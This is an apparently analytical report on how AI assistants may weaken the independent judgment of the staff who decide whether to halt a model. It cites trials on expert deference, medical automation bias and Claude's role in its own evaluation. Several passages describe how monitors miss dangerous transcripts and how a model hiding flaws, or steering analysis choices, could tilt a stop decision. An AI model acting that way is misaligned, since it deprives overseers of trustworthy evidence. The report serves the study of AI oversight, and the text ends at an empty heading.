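Staff in Anthropic's 2025 study said they now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues. One said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how they worked with their team, and one who depended on colleagues far less still took the most important questions to them. Others worked more with Claude than with any colleague. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

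In *When AI builds itself*, an employee recalls that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness". That awareness could matter for safety, because an engineer who asks a colleague about an odd test score gets a second opinion and also makes the colleague aware of the score. A colleague who hears about something strange from each of three people may see a pattern, but if those people ask Claude in separate sessions instead, each may get a reasonable explanation, with nobody connecting the three problems.

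Colleagues who do confer may also have consulted the same model first. Suppose that $n$ people each estimate a model's risk, that their errors are equally large, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. If $\rho$ is 0, five people count as five. If a shared assistant pushes $\rho$ up to 0.5, a made-up figure, five people count as about 1.7, and a hundred people still count as fewer than two. Nobody knows the true correlation among safety staff, and colleagues with the same training and employer would share some errors even without AI. But a company that adds reviewers gains much less than it expects if they all start from the same AI-written analysis.

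### Executives' own use

Almost nothing is public about how executives who can halt the models use AI in their own work. Anthropic asked respondents to its questionnaire how many people reported to them, so the company could compare managers with other staff, but its published results don't include that comparison.

The figures for engineers are a poor guide to how much executives use AI. Executives may use it less, because deputies already summarise documents for them, or more, because they spend so much of the day on long documents. But even an executive who never uses an assistant can depend on one if the people who prepare the evidence use one.

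### From test to memo

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful case because the company disclosed how the model had helped with its own evaluation. Several people handled the evidence before it reached the chief executive.

During training, Anthropic tested many snapshots of the model, including some without safety training, and based its assessment on the highest score any of them achieved. This is a sensible precaution, because a fault that lowers one snapshot's score doesn't matter if another scores higher. But it doesn't protect against a fault that lowers every score, which could arise in the shared test software that Opus 4.6 helped debug.

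How staff set up a test can also greatly change the result. In one automated evaluation, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of supporting tools as with Anthropic's standard set. An executive who sees only the lower score could badly underestimate the model, even if the score was calculated correctly.

Three specialist teams summarised the findings in a report, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised it before the decision.

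| Stage | Part played by AI models | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tests | Opus 4.6 debugged the software and fixed problems | Staff directed the work and accepted changes |
| Gathering results | Opus 4.6 took the tests, many of them automated | Outside experts probed the model; people attempted biology tasks with its help |
| Interpreting results | Opus 4.6 helped with the analysis | Staff gave their impressions, and 16 answered a survey |
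| Writing and checking the report | Not stated in Anthropic's account of the process | Specialist teams wrote it; the Stress Testing team criticised it |
| Deciding | Not stated in Anthropic's account of the process | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the published dossier in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that outside testers had only days with the model. He also concluded that most of the dossier was "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. The trial of biology tasks and the staff survey are exceptions, because their evidence came from people. But the survey may not be fully independent of Claude. Its respondents presumably formed their impressions by working with Claude, so anyone who had come to trust it too much would have answered with that same trust.

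The forum essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* credits Anthropic with more openness than any other leading lab, but argues that the company has acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. Both points seem fair. The openness also makes it hard to compare labs, because a company that discloses nothing may depend on its models just as heavily. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, praised the disclosure and called for independent evaluators "with real authority".

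Later dossiers continue the pattern. One that Anthropic published in April 2026 includes monitoring of the model's behaviour during training and an automated audit of its conduct. In such audits, one AI model typically invents situations and plays the user, and another grades the transcripts. The dossier also includes tests by outside organisations, so not all the evidence came from models.

### How a reader who never opens a chatbot can still depend on one

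Suppose an executive distrusts AI assistants and reads every safety report on paper, but a model debugged the code that produced the scores, graded the answers behind the averages and chose the transcripts in the appendix. The executive may reason carefully from the report and still reach a conclusion that the model's choices determined.

The test for independence from the start of this report makes this precise. There, $E$ was the evidence and $L$ the assistant's lean. Write $S(E, L)$ for the report that staff produce with the assistant's help. The executive never asks the assistant anything, so the decision depends only on the report. It is still not independent if

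$$D(S(E, \text{stop})) \neq D(S(E, \text{continue})).$$

The assistant doesn't need to persuade the executive of anything. It only needs to have influenced which facts are in the report.

Selection is the hardest part to check. Suppose a model reads 100,000 transcripts, 50 of which show dangerous behaviour, and flags 40 for human attention. Staff read all 40 and find that 30 are dangerous, so they know that three in four flags were right, but not that the model missed 20 dangerous transcripts. If they read 500 of the unflagged transcripts at random, they have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of those 20. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 14,000. OpenAI's alert system has the same problem. The problem is also getting worse because models are becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

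Removing AI from this process would probably make the evidence worse. In the example, staff who read 500 random transcripts without the monitor would most likely find no dangerous ones, whereas with it they find 30. Anthropic's testers also missed most of the dangerous commands that the automated checker caught. The monitor is useful for finding danger, but its failure to find any gives the executive much weaker grounds for letting a run continue.

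Some evidence reaches executives by other routes. In its dossier for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Incidents are hard to leave out of a summary once outsiders know about them. But they can't replace testing, because they reveal a danger only after a model has done something wrong.

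## Do experts adopt an AI agent's preference when no answer is clearly right?

An assistant can shape what an executive reads only if the specialists who prepare the report go along with it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which experts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time when neither option was a mistake. The trial tested the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

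### Fifty analysts and a coin

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. They had to estimate how much the programme helped, then recommend either rolling it out or discontinuing it.

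On the way they faced four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out from the study's design:

1. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs.
2. They could compare how productive the farms were, adjusting for known differences between them, or compare how much each group of farms changed over time. Statisticians call the second method difference-in-differences.
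3. They could assess the programme for all the cooperative's members or only for the farms that had enrolled.
4. They could give each farm equal weight or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Another coin flip set its lean on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its assigned options honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's German account of the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), no participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's views.

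The coin flips create two groups of analysts who differ only by chance, as the test for independence requires. Across the four choices, participants were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If that estimate is right, at least 72% of the choices would have been different had the agent favoured the other option, and at most 28% were independent. The 86% agreement rate is higher than 72% because people who ignore the agent still agree with it about half the time by chance.

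Many participants probably had no view to give up. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It is reasonable for people to adopt a competent adviser's suggestion when they have no view of their own.

The cases where people did have a view are harder to explain. Participants who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed it. The agent's lean raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. This result probably rests on few cases, because participants spoke first on at most 46 of the 200 choices and the coin would have set the agent against them on about half of those. The effect is still too large to attribute to chance, but the true switching rate could easily be 45% or 75%.

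Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when the researchers asked them to justify them, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, while 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent's preference every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

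Participants who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. Someone explaining why they used difference-in-differences will normally give the reason without adding that they first read it in a textbook. A participant persuaded by a good argument could fairly call the decision their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate persuasion from convenience. But if a company asked its staff how far they depend on a model, their answers would greatly understate its influence.

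### How small choices settle a large one

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted the recommendation by 17 points (p = 0.069). A gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect, so the result didn't meet the usual 5% standard. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a shift of about 35 points. The agent's lean also made participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

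This is not reassuring, because the agent had already influenced the estimates that mostly determined participants' recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the four randomly assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A pattern that researchers look for after the fact in 50 people may well shrink in a second trial, but the mechanism is simple enough to illustrate with made-up numbers.

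Suppose the cooperative should expand the programme only if it raises productivity by at least 3.5%. The most favourable options on all four choices give an estimate of 5.6%. Switching to the other option lowers the estimate each time, for a sensible reason:

| Switch | Why the estimate falls | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| From yield per hectare to yield relative to costs | Advised farms also spend more on fertiliser | −1.2 |
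| From comparing levels to comparing changes | The farms that enrolled were already doing better | −1.6 |
| From enrolled farms to all members | Farms that stayed out would gain less from advice | −1.0 |
| From weighting by production to equal weights | Large farms gain the most | −0.6 |

No single switch brings the estimate below 3.5%. The first two together lower it to 2.8%, and all four lower it to 1.2%. Of the 16 possible combinations, 7 support a rollout.

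Suppose analysts follow the agent on each choice 86% of the time, regardless of whether they followed it on the others. About 93% of analysts will then end up above the bar if the agent favours the higher estimate on all four choices, compared with about 4% if it favours the lower estimate on all four. The agent can produce this difference without expressing an opinion on whether to expand the programme.

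Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that they delegated routine work to Claude and kept high-stakes decisions for themselves. In this example, analysts who did the same would still have reached the conclusion that the agent's preferences implied, because they would have been on guard only at the last step, after the earlier steps had determined the result.

### The same arithmetic at a capability threshold

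The safety lead makes many choices of this kind. Suppose a company gives a model 100 hacking tasks and treats a 50% success rate as the sign that the model has crossed a capability threshold. The model solves 38 tasks on the first try.

An analyst might instead count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, because a real attacker can keep trying. That raises the score to 46%. The analyst then finds that the grading code for 10 tasks is unreliable. The model solved none of those, so dropping them raises the score to 46 out of 90, or 51%. The model also refused to attempt 6 of the remaining tasks. If the analyst drops these too, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals, the score rises to 46 out of 84, or 55%.

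Someone could defend the opposite choice at every step, arguing that first attempts show how reliable the model is, that dropping tasks after seeing the results looks like cherry-picking, and that refusals should count because they are part of how the model behaves. An assistant with a mild preference for the conventional option each time would give the lead a score of 38%, well below the threshold, while one with the opposite preferences would give 55%. Choices in real evaluations can matter even more, since a different set of supporting tools more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on one evaluation.

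OpenAI's precaution for unclear cases would help a lead who saw both scores, because they could hardly claim to have ruled anything out. But the memo could include only the 38% without containing anything false, and a lead who saw only that score would have no reason to feel uncertain.

Herdagdelen and colleagues write that if experts already defer to AI systems on judgment calls, those systems' preferences will determine consequential decisions, "including in the research meant to keep AI safe and aligned".

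### Why a reviewer would find nothing wrong

Companies usually protect themselves against bad analysis by having someone check it for bugs, misused methods and claims that the data don't support. The hacking example has none of these errors. KIberblick makes the same point about software teams, where a review that only looks for errors will miss the agent's influence on a design because the design isn't wrong.

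Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how well review works when no answer is clearly right. They gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Agents working on the same question had the same data and were all told to analyse it rigorously. Each tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different, often opposite, results.

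A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of them, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass did not guarantee quality. But the AI reviewer passed analyses from both sides at about the same rate, so this kind of review can remove weak analyses without correcting the tilt in the rest.

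The agents' records show how an honest analyst can arrive at a preferred answer. Two agents found nearly the same result, a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took it as evidence. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and tried another. Either reaction is reasonable. The two sides' estimates were almost identical in the first round. The gap grew as the agents chose what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report.

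Staff who assess a dangerous model face the same temptation. An alarming score on a deception test may come from a fault in the test, so a good analyst investigates. A reassuring score may also come from a fault, but analysts are under less pressure to look for one. If an assistant suggests three further checks after every alarming result and none after a reassuring one, the final report will be biased towards continuing, even though each check is sound.

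A reviewer could detect this only by looking at the unreported analyses. Miao and colleagues propose measuring it with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In earlier work by human research teams, they found that 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. People were reporting unusual analyses well before AI agents existed, but agents make this faster and cheaper, since each analysis in the study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

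### Does the result apply outside the trial?

The researchers told the agent to take a side, so the 86% figure is probably too high for everyday use. The agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary assistant might set out both, and users might then decide for themselves more often.

But ordinary assistants have preferences too. When the researchers ran the agent on the task without assigning it a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choice would have produced any given combination of five in about 3% of runs. This shows that a lean exists without hidden instructions and that almost every user would meet the same one, though not how hard the agent would argue for those options when working with a person. In the trial, the leans were set by separate coin flips, so they often opposed each other and partly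 cancelled out, whereas a model's own preferences would push everyone towards the same combination.

The participants also differ from people who can halt a model. They knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The data were synthetic, and no real farm depended on the answer. A safety lead who has run deception tests for years would more often have a view before seeing the assistant's answer, and would have stronger reasons to defend it. This is probably the best reason to expect less deference at AI companies. But the hardest decisions about halting a model concern abilities that no earlier model had, so even specialists are partly new to the subject. An on-call engineer with 30 minutes to clear an alarm also has less time than the participants did.

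The late registration of the analysis plan matters less. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't choose a method after seeing which one gives an interesting result. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered theirs after 17 of the 50 participants had begun. No reasonable change of plan could explain a 72-point effect, but one could more easily explain the smaller results. The strongest evidence about the final recommendation, the 82% prediction, was not in the registered plan.

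The trial compared an AI adviser that leaned one way with one that leaned the other, not with a human adviser. KIberblick points out that people have long been known to stay close to the first number or proposal they hear, which psychologists call anchoring, and a confident colleague who spoke first might have had just as much influence. If so, the problem is older than AI, but a committee whose members all consult the same model may hear only one first proposal, whereas members who each consult a different colleague will hear a range.

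Deferring to the agent seems harmless when a single analyst is choosing how to weight some farms, since both options are defensible. But a company asks a named person for a stop decision because it wants that person's judgment as well as the model's. According to KIberblick, the researchers conclude that a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgment.

Expertise may offer some protection. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science using an AI agent on a company's hiring test for data scientists. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's work, even if that meant leaving the test unfinished. Such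 scrutiny catches invalid work, but it would not by itself reveal that the agent favours one of two valid options.

### Do agents make everyone's analysis alike?

If every company's analysts adopted the same model's preferences, their conclusions would converge. The 91% figure suggests this could happen, but *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026) gives reasons to doubt it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues took a question that 73 human research teams had already studied using identical data, again about immigration and support for social policy. They ran Claude Code on it 20 times and OpenAI's coding agent Codex 20 times, with no human help.

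Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. A typical human team fitted about 16 statistical models, while Codex averaged 18 per run and Claude Code 53. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human team's, but their estimates were broadly similar. Most results from all three groups were compatible with immigration having no effect.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the trial recorded which of two options the agent chose at five fixed points, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted everything the agents tried. An agent can try 50 models and still prefer the same one every time. The agents were also quite uniform on some choices. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its runs. Claude Code's estimates clustered more tightly around zero than the human teams' did, and 4% of Claude Code's estimates were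 significantly positive, compared with 19% of the human teams'.

Variation in an assistant's preference across runs also does little to help a person who sees only one run. If the preference changed at random from day to day, a safety lead who adopted it would still be letting the assistant decide. The company as a whole would benefit, because five leads with five different preferences would at least disagree, and they would learn from the disagreement that the evidence didn't settle the matter.

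The study also conflicts with the work of Miao and colleagues on how much an agent's beliefs matter. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents an anti-immigration outlook, which changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Miao and colleagues used similar data and found that agents with opposing beliefs reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The two teams used different models. The design probably matters too, since Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single result out of 100, which gave its beliefs another chance to affect the outcome. Executive briefings tend to work like that, because a memo has room for one headline number.

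Alizadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the request itself, telling the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. This was mostly because it left out the rule for deciding how many supportive results were enough. Few safety leads would explicitly tell an assistant to be one-sided, but a hurried executive might ask it to confirm that a model is below the threshold. If the assistant responded in the same way, every number in its memo would be correct, and a reader would have to notice that the memo left out what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

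## Do professionals notice when the AI is wrong?

Experts who go along with an assistant on debatable choices might still catch its clear mistakes. Researchers can test this with questions that have a known right answer, and most of their experiments with professionals come from medicine. Doctors in these studies caught many of the AI's mistakes, but they also gave up some of their own correct answers.

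### Physicians and a system that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and either kept or changed their own answer.

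Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The 46 physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of them did worse with CORA.

These totals depend heavily on how often CORA was right, so they don't show how well the physicians told good advice from bad. For that, Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates:

- The adoption rate covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of them (110 of 171).
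- The keep rate covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of them (31 of 48).

Someone who ignored CORA would have an adoption rate of 0% and a keep rate of 100%, and someone who always copied it would have the reverse. The ideal is 100% for both. The physicians clearly did not just copy CORA, but they gave up about a third of the correct answers that it disputed.

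Both rates depended on whether the citations seemed to support CORA's answer. The adoption rate was 76.9% when a physician judged that at least one passage supported the answer, and 34.0% when none seemed to. The keep rate fell from 92.0% without apparent support to 34.8% with it, so physicians were much worse at rejecting wrong answers that came with a plausible source. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct.

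The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, so the true figure could be from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which citations looked supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have already found the answer convincing and read the passage generously. If so, the citation didn't cause their mistake, but they still made it after checking the citation.

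A memo to a safety lead might link each claim to a page of the logs. If the lead opens a link and checks only that the page covers the right test and model snapshot, they could miss that it doesn't support the claim.

### Wrong advice in other specialities

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

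The physicians who received faulty advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice, so the gap on the faulty cases was presumably about twice as large. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap reflects help the first group didn't get. The trial also had no untrained physicians to compare them with, so the course may have helped somewhat.

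Radiologists became much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably not accept an error rate of 12 in 40, but the way the experiment built trust resembles ordinary use.

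Professionals may have the same problem with advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it had that label.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of automation bias that sounds far lower, at about 7%. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 new ones, about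 7% of all assisted estimates.

That figure is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate for Chanda's physicians, calculated the same way, would be only about 2% (17 of 736), because CORA was seldom wrong. So the pathologists weren't necessarily harder to mislead than the physicians. Some of the 38 cases might have happened without the AI, since an expert's estimate can move from one side of 25% to the other in two weeks, and no group repeated the task unaided.

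In the pathology study, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI, but the changes that crossed the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. A similar average could mislead a company judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since the company cares mainly about which side of the line the model is on.

### Are experts safer on their own ground?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) are more optimistic in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Among the studies they surveyed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts tasks outside their normal work. Studies in which experts did their own kind of task found much weaker bias or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that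 many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI.

This explanation is plausible, and safety staff do have a stake in their decisions. But Chanda's physicians were answering questions in their own field, and the radiologists read mammograms for a living. Both groups still followed a lot of wrong advice, which a lack of relevant expertise can't explain. A lack of incentive might explain part of the result, because no patient depended on their answers. The four studies that found no bias are also hard to interpret, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

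Dratsch's experiment is better evidence on expertise because radiologists at every level read the same images. Very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's errors far better than novices, but their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. The pathologists with more years in the job also relied less on the AI.

Military cadets also did better than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for young members of the public with a university background. They also switched their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively.

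The cadets' training in AI may have helped, but they were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can do a task themselves can much more easily notice when the advice is wrong. The safety lead will have this advantage mainly for familiar tests.

Distrusting AI can be just as harmful as trusting it too much. In this experiment, rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Staff who trust AI too little could similarly dismiss an AI monitor's valid alarm about a training run and fail to halt a dangerous model.

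### What makes people miss the errors

People check less when checking takes more effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowd workers, who reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections flagged fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

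Deciding whether to halt a model involves the same imbalance in effort, on a larger scale. A lead who accepts a memo in favor of continuing has no more work to do, while one who disputes it may have to spend the night going through logs to find the errors in the memo.

Some errors are also much harder to spot than others. The crowd workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. A safety lead would probably spot a wrong number in a table, but could more easily miss that the assistant had applied the wrong definition of a successful attack throughout.

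According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking its output is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. This may be why CORA's citations were such a weak safeguard. To know whether a cited passage settled a question, a physician needed much of the knowledge required to answer it.

The pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They wrongly crossed the 25% line 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They also generally moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. Time pressure therefore seems to have made the errors larger without making them more common, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a change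 in frequency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says accountability appears to affect the strength of automation bias, but its effect is harder to assess. In the emissions experiment, a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but an executive whose name is on a release decision has far more at stake. Whether that helps depends on what people would blame the executive for. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Halting a model is a visible action, so a cautious executive might feel safer letting it continue, especially if an analysis on file recommended that.

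Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor in the emissions experiment. Participants who had been sceptical of AI a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues didn't manipulate attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed from other participants in other ways. The West Point result fits this pattern, because the cadets were less inclined than the public to think AI more accurate than people, though they were more enthusiastic about its uses. People who build AI models for a living are probably more impressed by them than most people are, but safety staff also spend their days looking for the models' faults.

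*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before making their own judgment. The physicians in Chanda's study always answered first, so their keep rate is probably higher than that of a lead who reads the memo before forming a view.

Finally, people learn which assistants to distrust only if they find out when they were misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of hard reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the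 accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that a good record made no difference.

The participants were not professionals, and the questions were hard enough that most people were close to guessing. But staff authorized to halt a model rarely get such feedback either.

### How accurate must an assistant be to help?

The adoption and keep rates make it possible to calculate when an assistant reduces the number of hazards a reviewer misses. The example below is only illustrative because it uses rates from dermatology, and nobody has measured them for safety staff.

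Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 30% of hazards, close to the 29% of questions that the physicians in Chanda's study first got wrong. Suppose also that the assistant flags a share $q$ of the hazards and labels the rest harmless. Assume its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, and that the reviewer never changes an answer the assistant agrees with.

When the assistant is right, the reviewer corrects 64.3% of their own misses, so they still miss $0.30 \times 0.357 = 0.107$ of the hazards. When it is wrong, they miss the original 30% and also give up 35.4% of the hazards they had spotted, which adds $0.70 \times 0.354 = 0.248$. Overall,

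$$\text{miss rate} = 0.107q + 0.548(1-q).$$

This is below 30% only if $q$ is more than about 56%. If the assistant recognises a smaller share of hazards than that, the reviewer would do better alone.

With the rates for advice that seems well cited (76.9% and 34.8%), the formula becomes $0.069q + 0.756(1-q)$, and the bar rises to about 66%. Good citations make a good assistant slightly more useful and a bad one much more harmful:

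| Hazards the assistant recognises | Reviewer's miss rate, advice in general | Reviewer's miss rate, well-cited advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% |

CORA easily exceeded both thresholds. The published counts imply that it was right in about 87% of the decisions, which is why the physicians improved. Similarly, an assistant that recognises most hazards would make a safety team better at finding them, even if the team sometimes accepted its mistakes.

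Uncertainty in the keep rate alone could put the 56% threshold anywhere from about 44% to 64%. The threshold also depends on the reviewer. If a reviewer working alone misses only 10% of hazards, there are fewer errors for the assistant to correct and more correct judgments it could reverse, so it must recognise about 83% of hazards to be worth using. Better reviewers may also be less likely to give up a correct answer when the assistant disagrees, as the very experienced radiologists were, which would lower that figure.

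As an AI assistant improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

The formula counts missed hazards but not needless halts. It also assumes that the assistant and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes, which wasn't quite true in dermatology. CORA was wrong on about 20% of the questions that physicians had first answered incorrectly, compared with 9% of those they had answered correctly. When the assistant and the reviewer miss the same hazard, no disagreement prompts the reviewer to look again.

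### Why an assistant may miss its own flaws

An assistant could recognise 90% of hazards in general and still recognise very few of its own. If a model writes unsafe code because it misinterprets how a security setting works, the same error will probably cause it to miss the hazard when it reviews the code.

Earlier checks also remove the hazards that AI is good at finding. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test, so its $q$ was 89% for the whole set but zero for the commands that got past it. If a reviewer asked the same checker about one of those commands, it would most likely call it safe again. With the borrowed rates, a reviewer who would miss 30% of these commands working alone would miss about 55% after asking the checker.

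Something similar can happen during training. A company tests its model, often with the help of other models, and trains it to stop the bad behaviour it finds. The flaws that remain are mostly ones the testing missed, so a related model that helped with the testing is a poor judge of whether any remain. If a model were deliberately hiding something, its advice about itself could be worse than useless, because it would be most reassuring where the danger was greatest.

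Still, $q$ need not be low. A model reading a transcript may recognise a flaw it would have produced itself, as writers do when they reread their own drafts, and a different company's model may not share the flaw at all. But a high score on ordinary bugs is weak evidence about $q$ for the hazards behind a stop decision. A company could estimate that $q$ by planting flaws and counting how many the assistant finds, though flaws that staff know how to plant are probably easier to find than ones nobody has thought of.

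## Do AI assistants make people too sure of themselves to stop?

The decision to halt a model often depends on people admitting that they don't know enough to continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms and its precaution for unclear cases both rely on someone being willing to say "we don't know". An AI assistant can weaken both safeguards, even without recommending anything, if it makes people feel sure when the evidence hasn't improved.

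### Saying "I don't know"

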